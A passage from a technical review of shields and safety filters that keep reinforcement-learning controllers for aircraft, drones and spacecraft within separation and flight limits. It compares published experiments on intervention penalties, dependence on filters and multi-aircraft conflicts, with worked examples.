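Krasowski and colleagues compared shielding methods on two control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor, with five learning algorithms. None of the shielded agents violated the safety rule. Replacement gave the best performance on average, and penalising each intervention improved training. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), whose test systems include a car's cruise control, reports the opposite ranking, with pre-shielded agents ahead of post-shielded ones. The mask that Krasowski and colleagues had to devise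 for continuous actions could exclude some safe actions, which may have put masking at a disadvantage. Neither result comes from aircraft separation.

With a shield that masks unsafe actions, an agent also experiences hardly any of the losses of separation and near-losses that Groot and colleagues' agents learned from in dense traffic. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that a post-shield must stay on after training.

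### A viable set for hypersonic flight

*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) applies the same look-ahead to a single simulated aircraft cruising at an altitude of 35 kilometres and a speed of 2,500 metres per second. The agent chooses among 20 combinations of five angles of attack and four throttle settings. The aircraft must stay between Mach 4 and Mach 15 and below limits on dynamic pressure, structural load and heating.

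Rastgoftar divides the possible values of altitude, speed, flight-path angle and mass into about 10,000 cells. A program removes every cell in which all 20 actions would break a limit within one time step. It then removes the cells from which every remaining action leads to a removed cell, and repeats this until nothing changes. The remaining cells form the viable set, which corresponds to the safe set in the in-trail example. Each of these cells allows 1 to 20 actions, with the fewest near the limits. The agent learns with a table of values and applies the mask both when it acts and when it updates the table.

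The calculation tests each cell at one representative point, so it does not cover every state in the cell. In the in-trail example, a cell for gaps of 3.1 to 3.2 miles, tested at its midpoint, would count as safe at a closing speed of 20 knots. An aircraft with a gap of 3.105 miles would still lose separation, by a few thousandths of a mile. A designer can avoid this by testing the worst point in each cell, but the resulting shield is more restrictive.

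In the flight that Rastgoftar presents, the aircraft starts with its flight-path angle outside the desired range and returns to cruise without breaking any hard limits. The paper doesn't report the number of violations during training or compare the method with a one-step check, so the benefit of looking ahead remains unmeasured. It also leaves uncertainty in the model to future work.

### Shields that accept a small risk

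The shields described so far block any action that could lead to a violation. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates such a shield on a grid where one drone delivers a package while a second tries to collide with it. Over five runs, the shielded agent never violated safety and learned the task in a fraction of the time an unshielded agent needed. The shield handled avoiding the second drone, which was the hardest part of the task.

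If equipment can fail or wind can push an aircraft off course, there may be no action without risk. A probabilistic shield then permits an action if its risk stays below a threshold. The risk is the probability of a violation within the next $h$ steps, provided that the agent acts as safely as possible after this one:

$$\text{risk}_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p^{\min}_{h-1}(s').$$

Here $p^{\min}_{h-1}(s')$ is the lowest achievable probability of a violation in the remaining $h-1$ steps.

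Suppose the follower in the in-trail example fails to respond to 1 per cent of its commands and keeps its speed for 12 seconds each time. At a gap of 3.20 miles, slowing down has a risk of about 0.04 per cent and holding has a risk of about 3 per cent. A threshold of 5 per cent would permit both actions, while a threshold of 1 per cent would permit only slowing down.

The shield applies the threshold to each decision separately, rather than to a whole flight or training run, and ignores earlier risks that turned out well. Small risks therefore add up over many encounters.

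In a second demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone flew between buildings, and the wind had a 5 per cent chance of displacing it at each step. The shields looked 20 steps ahead with thresholds of 0, 3 and 5 per cent, and lower thresholds led to fewer violations. The agent with a threshold of zero flew round the building and received less reward. The agents with thresholds of 3 and 5 per cent used the gap between the buildings and kept slightly further from the walls than an unshielded agent. They also learned faster than either the unshielded agent or the zero-threshold agent.

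Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, connect a program that calculates such shields to commonly used training software. The user supplies a model, a safety rule and a threshold. The program calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and then gives the agent a mask of allowed actions at each step.

The experiments tested the shield with PPO on two small grid worlds, with five runs per setting. In the first, the agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava and has a 10 per cent chance of slipping north or south. With thresholds of 1 and 0.1 per cent, the shielded agent had only a few violations and earned high rewards early. Without a shield, the agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In the second, an opponent patrols the grid. With a threshold of zero, the agent learned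 to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent, while the opponent was still catching the unshielded agent at the end of training. The program writes the model automatically for grids of this kind, but an air traffic researcher would have to build one.

### When the agent must learn the model too

Calculating a probabilistic shield requires the probability of each outcome, which the designer may not know. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that the designer knows which states can follow each action but not their probabilities. The program counts the outcomes as the agent trains. Every 1,000 episodes, it uses the counts to estimate a range for each probability and calculates a new shield.

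These ranges leave a choice. If an action has a risk of between 10 and 30 per cent and the threshold is 20, a robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks it, while an optimistic shield uses the lower figure and permits it. Narrow ranges take a lot of data. By Hoeffding's inequality, which one of the methods in the study uses, estimating a single probability to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence takes

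$$\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.05^2} \approx 738$$

observations.

A robust shield also blocks actions that the agent has seldom tried, so the agent may never collect the data needed to show that they are safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent bypass the shield at 5 per cent of steps and pick at random from all actions, safe or not. An episode of 20 steps has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one such step. When they instead confined exploration to actions the shield permitted, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test environments.

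One of the five environments is a simple collision avoidance problem with 1,665 states. An aircraft has to keep a minimum vertical distance from another that crosses its path and changes altitude at random. The first aircraft sometimes fails to follow the agent's instructions. In another environment, a vehicle earns rewards for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it. The table gives the share of unsafe episodes with the final policy, averaged over 100 runs.

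| Episodes between shield updates | Aircraft | Gravity well |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.9% | 0.0% |
| 500 | 10.5% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| 1,500 | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| 2,000 | 7.0% | 8.2% |

The shield's threshold was 5 per cent, but the aircraft exceeded it in every row. In most episodes it reached states where no action met the threshold, and the shield then permitted the safest action and any within 1 percentage point of it. More frequent updates made the aircraft less safe. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent first finds an imperfect route and has more data on it than on the alternatives, so a robust shield later rates that route as safer and keeps the agent on it.

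The adaptive shield was more useful near the gravity well. The final policy crashed in 99.2 per cent of episodes without a shield, about 4 per cent with the adaptive shield, and 4.5 per cent with a shield calculated from the true probabilities. In most environments, training with the adaptive shield resulted in about as many violations as training with the shield based on the true probabilities.

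The length of the look-ahead mattered most where danger came long after the choice that led to it. In one environment, the agent chooses between two roads and then follows its choice for 100 steps. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, it took the more rewarding road, and 40.1 per cent of episodes were unsafe. With a look-ahead of 100 steps or more, it took the safe road, and no episodes were unsafe.

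### Tests on aircraft separation

Researchers have tested very few shields on aircraft separation. The survey by Krasowski and colleagues covers 47 studies with hard safety guarantees. Eleven concern aerial vehicles, and none of those uses action masking. Brorholt and colleagues used a shield during training in an aircraft test, but the test involved only two aircraft and a simple model of their altitude.

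In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) tested a post-shield in realistic traffic, but only after training. They simulated about 65 delivery drones per episode on crossing and merging routes in BlueSky. A PPO policy chose whether each drone slowed down, held its speed or sped up. Zongo and Wei gave the drones false positions and speeds, as if satellite navigation had failed or an attacker had interfered with it. They counted an NMAC whenever two drones came within 100 metres of each other.

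Their shield, which they call an action filter, estimated the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the false data. It then scored each action by the distance and closing speed it would produce one second later. An action passed if its score was at least 80 per cent of the current score. If the policy's choice failed, the shield substituted the nearest action that passed.

The shield did not measurably change the number of near mid-air collisions (NMACs). Almost every state had an action the shield allowed, so a lack of allowed actions does not explain this result. At its most cautious setting, the shield overrode nearly all decisions even when the data were only slightly wrong, but this did not help. When the shield gave closing speed the greatest weight, the drones did worse than with no shield.

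Zongo and Wei attribute this to the one-step check. The policy had learned to resolve conflicts over many steps, and the shield interrupted these manoeuvres based only on the next second. A single speed change also alters the predicted distance one second later by less than 3 metres, so the check can barely distinguish the three actions by distance alone.

In another test, the policy received the worst-case positions and speeds, and nothing overrode its decisions. Averaged over all levels of interference, this cut NMACs from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode, although with correct data they rose from 0.02 to 0.08. These results provide little evidence about a shield that looks ahead to the safe set, or about a policy that trains with a shield from the start. Nobody appears to have published a test of either in a busy sector.

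### Where the guarantee ends

A shield protects only against what its model contains. If the follower in the in-trail example could slow by only 0.4 knots per second instead of 0.5, matching speeds would use up 0.14 miles. The shield would still let it hold at 3.18 miles, and the gap would later shrink to 2.97. The method of Alshiekh and colleagues treats any behaviour outside the model as a success for the agent, so the shield offers no protection once the model is wrong. Krasowski and colleagues accept a coarse model, provided it includes everything the real system can do.

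Old data cause a similar error. If the position report is 12 seconds old, a reported gap of 3.15 miles may already have shrunk to 3.08, and by then the follower can no longer keep separation. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends shields to delayed observations and tests them in a driving simulator.

Other aircraft may also behave differently from the model. For example, the leader may slow down too, at 0.5 knots per second and by up to 20 knots. If both aircraft start slowing at the same time, the closing speed stays at 20 knots for 40 seconds, and the follower then needs another 40 seconds to match speeds. The gap shrinks by 0.33 miles, three times as much as when the leader holds its speed. A shield that covers this case has to make the follower slow down earlier, even behind a leader that never changes speed. Some designers of robots and self-driving cars do not count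 violations that others cause as the fault of their own system, but aircraft in such a case have still lost separation.

The model also grows quickly with traffic. If each aircraft can be in 100 positions at 5 speeds, it has 500 states. Two aircraft together have 250,000 states, four have 62.5 billion, and the 30 in a D2MAV-A episode have about $10^{81}$. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* puts the current limit at billions of states, and Pranger and Könighofer describe their program as suitable only for small state spaces.

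A designer could instead calculate a shield for two aircraft and apply it to each of the 435 pairs among the 30. Each calculation would be small, but the results can conflict. For example, an aircraft may have to slow down to stay clear of the one ahead and speed up to stay clear of the one behind, which leaves it with no safe action even though each pair has one when considered alone.

Aircraft can also enter the sector when no safe action is available, for example 3.05 miles behind a leader that is 20 knots slower. The shield then usually picks the lowest-risk action, which may still end in a loss of separation. Turns and altitude changes would resolve many of these cases, but the model would then have to include headings and altitudes.

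## Safety filters that correct continuous commands

A safety filter, also called run time assurance (RTA), checks each command from the learned policy and corrects it if it would take the aircraft out of the safe set. It cannot work through a list of actions as a discrete shield does, because an aircraft can turn or accelerate by any amount within its limits. A simplex filter hands control to a backup controller, while a barrier filter makes the smallest correction that keeps the aircraft in the safe set.

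### Handing over to a backup controller

Suppose an aircraft is climbing towards another that holds its altitude directly above, and the two must stay 1,000 feet apart vertically. The policy commands $a$, the change in climb rate per second. To take illustrative numbers, the aircraft is climbing at 40 feet per second and can reduce its climb rate by at most 2 feet per second every second. Levelling off then takes 20 seconds and uses up 400 feet. With $z$ as the vertical gap in feet and $w$ as the climb rate in feet per second, the safe set is

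$$z \ge 1000 + \frac{w^2}{4}.$$

A simplex filter predicts the next state and applies

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{policy}} & \text{if the next state under } u_{\text{policy}} \text{ is in the safe set} \\ u_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In this example the backup controller levels off as fast as it can. A filter that checks once a second allows a command of +1 until the gap is about 1,461 feet, and below that it commands −2.

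Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, call a filter explicit if a formula defines its safe set, as it does here. An implicit filter simulates the policy's command for one step and the backup controller after that, and lets the command through if the simulated path breaks no limit. Their filter for a pendulum simulates up to 100 steps of the backup controller. Simulating the path removes the need for a formula but takes more computation, and a weak backup controller makes the filter intervene early. If the backup controller levelled off at half the possible rate, it would need 800 feet, and the filter would have to take over at a gap of about 1,800 feet.

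### Changing the command as little as possible

A barrier filter uses a control barrier function $h$, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. In the climb example, $h = z - 1000 - w^2/4$. The filter solves

$$\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) + \gamma\, h(x) \ge 0,$$

where $x$ is the state, $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\gamma$ is a positive constant (not the discount factor). The margin $h$ may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it, so at the edge of the safe set it cannot shrink at all. In the example, $\dot h = -w(1 + a/2)$, and the condition becomes

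$$a \le \frac{2\gamma h}{w} - 2.$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$ and a climb rate of 40 feet per second, the two filters treat a policy command of +1 very differently:

| Vertical gap | Command after the barrier filter | Command after the simplex filter |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 feet | +1 | +1 |
| 1,800 feet | 0 | +1 |
| 1,600 feet | −1 | +1 |
| 1,400 feet | −2 | −2 |

The barrier filter intervenes earlier and more gradually than the simplex filter, which overrides the command completely. A larger $\gamma$ makes the barrier filter intervene later. At $\gamma = 0.5$, it would not change the command of +1 until the gap was 1,520 feet.

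The barrier condition is useful only if the aircraft can always meet it. In the example it can, because $h$ accounts for the maximum rate of levelling off, so the filter never requires a value below −2 inside the safe set. A simpler $h$ depends only on distance. *Integrating Opinion Dynamics into Safety Control for Decentralized Airplane Encounter Resolution* (2025) uses the squared distance between two aeroplanes minus the square of the minimum separation, and makes each aeroplane responsible for half of the condition.

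A function of distance alone does not include the aircraft's manoeuvring limits, so the designer has to allow for them in another way. If $h$ in the climb example were just $z - 1000$, the condition would limit the climb rate to $\gamma(z-1000)$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, an aircraft climbing at 40 feet per second would reach this limit at a gap of 1,400 feet. It would then have to reduce its climb rate by 4 feet per second every second, twice as fast as it can.

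### What the learning algorithm records

When the policy commands +1 and the filter applies −2, the learning algorithm faces the same choice as with a shield that replaces actions. Hamilton and colleagues compare three ways to record the step, with $r$ as the reward for the step and $p$ as a penalty:

| Method | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original action | +1 | $r$ |
| Original action with a penalty | +1 | $r - p$ |
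| Corrected action | −2 | $r$ |

An agent that learns from the original action without a penalty may keep giving dangerous commands, which matters if someone later removes the filter. The penalty can be the same for every intervention or grow with the size of the correction. For example, if the penalty is $\alpha$ times the squared correction, it is $9\alpha$ for a change from +1 to −2 and $0.25\alpha$ for a change from −1.5 to −2.

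As with a shield, recording the corrected action suits SAC better than PPO, and continuous commands make the problem worse for PPO. PPO usually samples a continuous command from a normal distribution, then shifts the distribution's mean towards samples that turned out well and away from those that turned out badly. The shift is proportional to the sample's distance from the mean. If the mean is +1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a recorded action of −2 is six standard deviations away and shifts the mean six times as far as a typical sample. The policy would almost never have produced that action, so the update no longer estimates how to improve the policy.

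### Agents that succeed only with their filter

Hamilton and colleagues tested how the choice of record affects learning. They trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, filter and record. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions, so none involved aircraft. After training, they tested the agents both with and without the filter.

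In the docking tasks, the spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from its target and has to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches and is about 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres. The table shows the share of test runs in which PPO agents docked successfully.

| Task and filter | Record | Success with filter | Success without filter |
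|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, implicit simplex | Original action | 92% | 34% |
| 2D, implicit simplex | Original action with a penalty | 73% | 46% |
| 3D, implicit simplex | Original action | 50% | 44% |
| 3D, implicit simplex | Original action with a penalty | 89% | 92% |
| 2D, explicit simplex | Original action | 85% | 83% |
| 2D, explicit simplex | Original action with a penalty | 88% | 89% |
| 2D, explicit simplex | Corrected action | 0% | 0% |

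The agents in the first row had learned to rely on the filter, and most of their attempts failed without it. In 2D, a penalty narrowed the gap between success with and without the filter, but it also lowered success with the filter on. In 3D, it raised success in both tests. Dependence varied between agents that differed only in their random seed, so ten agents per combination give a rough picture of how often agents come to depend on the filter.

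Success rates can hide an agent's dependence on the filter. Agents trained with the explicit filter and no penalty had almost the same docking success rate when the filter was off, but they broke a speed limit at an average of 155 time steps per run, in runs that lasted about 230 steps. Agents trained with the penalty broke a limit at only 1.2 steps per run. For aircraft, testing only whether a policy still reaches its exits without the filter would miss any losses of separation on the way.

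PPO agents that learned from corrected actions never docked in the 2D test with the explicit filter. On the pendulum task, they lasted all 200 steps with the filter on but only 65 on average without it. SAC agents that learned from corrected actions balanced the pendulum for all 200 steps with or without the filter, as expected of an off-policy method. The 2D docking task is little help in judging SAC, because with the explicit filter its agents docked in at most 6 per cent of runs, whichever actions they learned from.

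Hamilton and colleagues also found that simplex filters led to better policies than barrier filters. They suggest that simplex filters, by intervening late, let the agent explore more varied situations, while the small early corrections of barrier filters keep it away from the edge of the safe set.

Across all the experiments, the agents that performed best when tested without a filter had also trained without one and had been penalized for violations. Training this way is not safe. When training must be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using a filter and penalizing the agent each time the filter intervenes.

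### How large the penalty has to be

Hamilton and colleagues left the size of the penalty to later work. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) varied it by a factor of a thousand. They trained PPO to fly a simulated drone along a figure-eight path within limits on position, speed, angle and rate of turn. The permitted area was 5 per cent smaller than the path, so a drone that followed the path exactly would break the limits.

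The drone experiments used a predictive filter. Fifty times a second, it searches for a sequence of 20 commands that keeps the drone within its limits and ends in a region where a known controller can hold it safely. The filter picks the sequence that changes the policy's command least, applies the first command and repeats the search. It allows for errors in its model up to a set bound. Training with the filter included a penalty of $\alpha$ times the squared correction, and every episode started in a state from which the filter could find a safe sequence.

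| Training method | Training steps with a violation | Test score with filter | Test score without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 82.8% | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 67.0% | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.23% | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.22% | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 10$ | 0.22% | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 100$ | 0.22% | 202.4 | 202.3 |

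The score measures how closely the drone follows the path, with a maximum of 250. When the penalty was small, the drone followed the path well with the filter and hardly at all without it. At $\alpha = 10$, the average score was the same with and without the filter. An experiment with only one penalty value could therefore have shown either severe dependence on the filter or none.

However, when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues switched the filter off, the policies at every setting broke the limits, though less often with larger penalties. The researchers advise against removing the filter.

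The filter cut violations during training from 82.8 to about 0.2 per cent of steps. The remaining violations occurred because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues let the filter exceed the limits slightly, with a penalty, so that its calculation always had a solution. Each training step took about five times as long, but the drone needed far fewer steps to learn.

Training with the filter also made flight smoother when the filter was on. A policy trained without a filter may repeatedly issue commands that would cross a limit while the filter repeatedly corrects them, which causes jerky motion called chattering. In the simulated tests, the commands of policies trained with the filter and $\alpha = 1$ changed less than half as fast as those of policies trained with neither filter nor penalty.

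For tests on a real drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained new policies in a more realistic simulation. Violations still occurred in 2.7 to 11.9 per cent of training steps with the filter, depending on the penalty, compared with 47.7 per cent with neither filter nor penalty. The model was less accurate in this case. They had also set the error bound at 0.05, the mean plus three standard deviations, although the largest measured error was 0.13, so the filter's guarantee did not cover the largest errors.

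### Filters that stay on

If the filter stays on in service, dependence on it does not have to reduce performance. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove this for a perfect filter $\phi$, which never changes a safe action and always replaces an unsafe one with a safe one:

$$\phi(s,a) = a \ \text{ if } a \text{ is safe in } s, \qquad \phi(s,a) \text{ is safe in } s \ \text{ for every } a.$$

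An agent that trains behind such a filter can still take every safe action but no unsafe ones. The best policy it can learn, combined with the filter, therefore achieves as much reward as the best policy that never violates safety. This holds even if the agent receives no penalty and no information that the filter exists. The theorem does not apply if the filter is removed.

The barrier filter in the climb example is not perfect in this sense. At a gap of 1,800 feet it changes a command of +1 to 0, although the aircraft could still accelerate its climb for a second and level off in time. This may partly explain why Hamilton and colleagues' agents learned better with simplex filters.

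The theorem also assumes that every episode starts in the safe set and that the environment does not change. The second assumption fails if neighbouring aircraft are learning at the same time.

Oh and colleagues recorded no violations during training over five seeds in two driving tasks with a simulated robot car. Their filter simulated each proposed action, followed by a backup policy that brought the car to a stop. A stationary car is safe in those tasks, but an aeroplane has no equivalent state, because even a holding pattern is safe only while other aircraft stay out of it. In the same experiments, a faster filter that used a neural network's estimate of safety instead of simulation allowed some violations during training, though fewer than the methods without a filter.

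Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, also train the policy behind a filter without a penalty, but the filter itself is learned. One network estimates $Q_h(s,a)$, the worst harm that will follow an action if all later actions are as safe as possible. Another network turns the policy's action $a$ into an executed action $a'$, and training makes this quantity small:

$$\lVert a' - a \rVert^2 + \lambda \max\big(0,\; Q_h(s,a') + \delta\big),$$

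where $\delta$ is a safety margin and $\lambda$ is the weight on safety. If safe actions exist, the filter looks for the one nearest to the policy's choice. If none exists, a large $\lambda$ makes it choose the action with the least predicted harm. An aircraft that enters a sector already too close to another is in that position. With harm defined as the shortfall from the minimum distance, the filter would try to keep the closest approach as wide as possible.

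With this filter, a simulated humanoid robot walked without entering protected areas in 99.95 per cent of runs, compared with 80.4 per cent without a filter, and earned 97 per cent of the unfiltered reward. When a push made violations hard to avoid, it stayed out of those areas in 85.5 per cent of runs with the filter and 21.5 per cent without one.

In a simple task of moving along a line, setting the weight $\lambda$ to a quarter of its usual value reduced the share of safe runs from 100 to 0.01 per cent. Zhang and colleagues note that the filter has no formal guarantee because of learning errors.

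Violations also occur during training with this filter. The filter makes almost no corrections at first, and the safety network learns from unsafe situations stored in its memory.

### Why the findings on penalties and dependence differ

Hamilton and colleagues and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues recommend penalizing interventions, while Oh and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use no penalty. Much of the disagreement comes from whether the filter stays on after training. Hamilton and colleagues rank their methods by how the agents perform without a filter, and in that setting the penalty is one of the few signals that distinguish dangerous commands from safe ones. Oh and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues keep the filter on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a study of robots in competitive games, likewise calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, so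 that the policy can learn to avoid unnecessary corrections.

The results with the filter removed are consistent with this. *CBF-RL* (2025) trained robot policies with a barrier filter, a safety term in the reward, both, or neither. Without the filter, the policy trained with both could still reach its goal, but the one trained with the filter alone performed much worse.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues do keep the filter on, and they still got their best score with a moderate penalty, though only slightly. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to the best policy an agent could learn behind a perfect filter. A penalty may still help an agent with limited training behind an imperfect filter.

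A filter can work less well when it is added to a policy that trained without it. FAITH includes a test in which the policy trained without experiencing the filter's corrections. On a car-driving task, its reward with the filter fell from 19.2 to 9.0, and the share of safe runs fell from 100 to 98.4 per cent. The same problem may also have contributed to the failed drone test by Zongo and Wei, who added a barrier check to a policy that had trained without one. They name two further causes, the hand-designed barrier function and the filter's restriction to three coarse speed changes.

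### Air taxis and the leaky corner

Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, applied a barrier filter to simulated air taxis. The aircraft flew at 60 to 175 knots and could not stop or change altitude. They could turn at up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) per second and received turn-rate and acceleration commands once a second.

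Choi and colleagues calculated the safe set for two aircraft by reachability analysis, a method that works out which states an aircraft can reach or avoid given its limits. For each relative state $s$ of the pair, a program finds the largest minimum distance that the two can keep if both manoeuvre as well as possible:

$$V(s) = \max_{a_1,\, a_2}\; \min_{t \ge 0}\; \text{distance}(t).$$

The safe set contains the states in which $V(s)$ is at least the separation minimum $r$. For example, suppose two air taxis fly straight at each other at 57 metres per second each, and both turn right at the full rate. They come closest about 8 seconds after they start turning. To stay 1,500 feet (457 metres) apart, they have to start turning when they are at least 1,118 metres apart. A filter that first intervened at 600 metres would be too late, even though the air taxis would not yet have lost separation.

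The barrier function is $B(s) = V(s) - r$, so it takes the limits on turning and acceleration into account. If both aircraft cooperate, each solves the same problem,

$$\min_{a_1,\,a_2}\; \lVert a_1 - a_1^{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 + \lVert a_2 - a_2^{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot B + \gamma B \ge 0,$$

and then flies its own part of the answer. The relative state of a pair consists of five numbers: two for position, one for heading and one for each speed. Calculating $V$ for all such states took less than an hour on a graphics processor, and the program has to do it only once.

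As with pairwise shields, guaranteeing safety for each pair does not guarantee it for the group. In one of Choi and colleagues' examples, an air taxi meets two others, both between 1.3 and 1.5 kilometres away. One is crossing its path from the left, and the other is coming the opposite way on its right. Each of the three pairs is in its safe set, so any two of the aircraft could avoid each other if the third were not there. With all three present, the aircraft lose separation even though they all try to avoid it. Researchers call such a state a leaky corner. It belongs to every pairwise safe set, but no combination of commands satisfies all the constraints together.

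An exact calculation for three aircraft would need nine numbers to describe each state instead of five, which would make the table of states millions of times larger. Choi and colleagues instead prove a simpler condition for a single aircraft, which can keep separation from all its neighbours if every pair it belongs to is in its safe set and at most one neighbour is close enough to force a loss of separation through its worst-case manoeuvres. The aircraft can cooperate with that neighbour, and the others still have room to stay clear of the aircraft. The condition does not ensure that the neighbours' own manoeuvres are compatible with one another.

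From this condition they derive a conflict range, the distance beyond which even the worst behaviour by a neighbour cannot force a loss of separation. For a minimum of 2,200 feet it is 4,600 feet. During training, an aircraft receives a penalty if two or more others are inside its conflict range and approaching. For each of them, the penalty is

$$\max(0,\; r_{\text{conflict}} - d)\;\times\;\max(0,\; -p \cdot v),$$

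where $d$ is the distance, $p$ the relative position and $v$ the relative velocity. A single neighbour costs nothing, because the filter can deal with one. The policy therefore learns to avoid crowded situations, and the filter resolves the encounters that remain. If several neighbours are nearby, the filter acts only on the pair with the smallest value of $B$.

### Two scenarios over the San Francisco Bay Area

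Choi and colleagues tested the method on hypothetical peak traffic based on estimates of air taxi demand. The minimum separation was 1,500 feet. In the merging scenario, eight aircraft from the north and east of the Bay joined one corridor into San Francisco after departing within about a minute of each other. In the intersection scenario, 16 aircraft flew along two crossing corridors, from Fremont to San Francisco and from Oakland to Redwood City, with departures about 90 seconds apart.

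The test compared three policies. The "safety-blind" policy was trained with neither the filter nor a safety penalty, another with the filter but no penalty, and the proposed policy with both. A poster by Choi and colleagues labels the safety-blind aircraft in the merging test "safety filtered", so they too had the filter on when tested. The figures are averages over 25 episodes. Choi and colleagues use "near-collision" for what this report calls a loss of separation, and they report it as a percentage of the recorded flight data.

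| Scenario | Policy | Mean travel time | Share of data with a loss of separation | Share with several aircraft inside the conflict range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | Safety-blind | 675.6 s | 0.055% | 2.4% |
| Merging | Filter, no penalty | 617.9 s | 0.042% | 5.5% |
| Merging | Filter and penalty | 450.5 s | 0.021% | 3.2% |
| Intersection | Safety-blind | 987.4 s | 0.058% | 2.1% |
| Intersection | Filter, no penalty | 780.5 s | 0.129% | 3.8% |
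| Intersection | Filter and penalty | 660.8 s | 0.056% | 1.6% |

The proposed policy was the fastest in both scenarios. When merging, its share of separation losses was less than half that of the safety-blind policy. At the intersection, the two shares were almost equal, but these shares understate the difference because slow flights produce more data. Multiplying each share by the travel time gives the time spent too close per flight, which was about a third lower for the proposed policy at the intersection and three-quarters lower when merging.

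Training with the filter alone gave mixed results. At the intersection, the resulting policy had more than twice the share of separation losses that the safety-blind policy had. The crowding penalty seems to have been essential there, which fits the idea that the remaining losses came from encounters between several aircraft.

These percentages represent small counts. If they refer to each aircraft's data at one-second intervals, 0.021 per cent is about 19 seconds of flight over all 25 merging episodes, and 0.055 per cent is about 74 seconds. A few encounters could account for the difference, and Choi and colleagues give no measure of how much these results vary.

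Air taxis lost separation under every policy, even with the filter on. By contrast, a filter of the same design prevented all violations among simulated quadrotors, except when they started in an unsafe state. Quadrotors can stop and move in any direction, so they can escape situations in which an air taxi has to keep flying forward.

### A filter that was off while the agents explored

Choi and colleagues kept the filter and the crowding penalty off for the first half of training. They then switched both on and gradually raised the separation minimum from zero to its final value, increasing the conflict range along with it. They did this because a filter that is on from the start can keep agents from exploring enough and make them too cautious.

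In the quadrotor simulations, policies trained with the filter and no penalty reached an average of 1.75 of 2 waypoints with the gradual introduction and 1.58 without it. In a narrow corridor shared by three drones, the figures were 2.78 and 2.17 of 3. A penalty on the size of corrections, like the one Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used for a single drone, halved the time that drones spent in crowded situations but reduced the average number of waypoints reached from 1.75 to 1.26. With several aircraft, many corrections are a normal part of giving way, and penalizing them can teach an aircraft to stay back instead.

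This schedule offers little protection during training. Nothing prevented losses of separation in the first half of training, and early in the second half the filter enforced only a fraction of the final minimum separation. Choi and colleagues do not report how many losses occurred. Their results are evidence that the method can produce a better policy for use with a filter, but they do not show that air taxis can learn this way without violations.

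Leaving the filter on from the first episode would prevent many of those losses, but it would reduce performance, as in the quadrotor tests. It would not prevent all of the losses, because four air taxis trained together and an untrained policy could steer three of them into a leaky corner, where the filter has no safe command to give.

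## Starting from an existing policy or conflict-resolution rule

An agent can start training with a policy trained elsewhere, a conflict-resolution rule or a record of what controllers did, instead of an untrained network. Each can shorten or avoid the phase of random behaviour, but producing the policy, rule or record may also have caused violations.

### Reusing a policy from another sector

Brittain and colleagues tested this with D2MAV-A. They built a fourth training environment in which each episode used the routes of a randomly chosen sector (A, B or C). They trained one network from the weights that had converged in sector C and another from random weights. They again defined convergence as a perfect average score over 150 episodes.

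| Starting weights | Episodes to converge in sector C beforehand | Episodes to converge on the mixture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 37,172 | 37,172 |
| From sector C | 68,912 | 908 | 69,820 |

The pretrained network converged on the mixture about 41 times as fast, though about a third of the episodes came from sector C, which it had already learned. It trained on only about 600 episodes from sectors A and B, whereas learning sector B alone from scratch had taken 17,390, so much of what it had learned in sector C evidently carried over. The experiment did not include a sector outside the original three.

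The pretrained policy did well from the start but got slightly worse before it improved. Brittain and colleagues suggest that this happened because the weights were adjusting to the new sectors. All three sectors share one network, so an update that helps in sector B can change how aircraft behave in sector C. A designer who relied on a pretrained policy to be safe from the first episode would have to allow for a temporary drop in performance.

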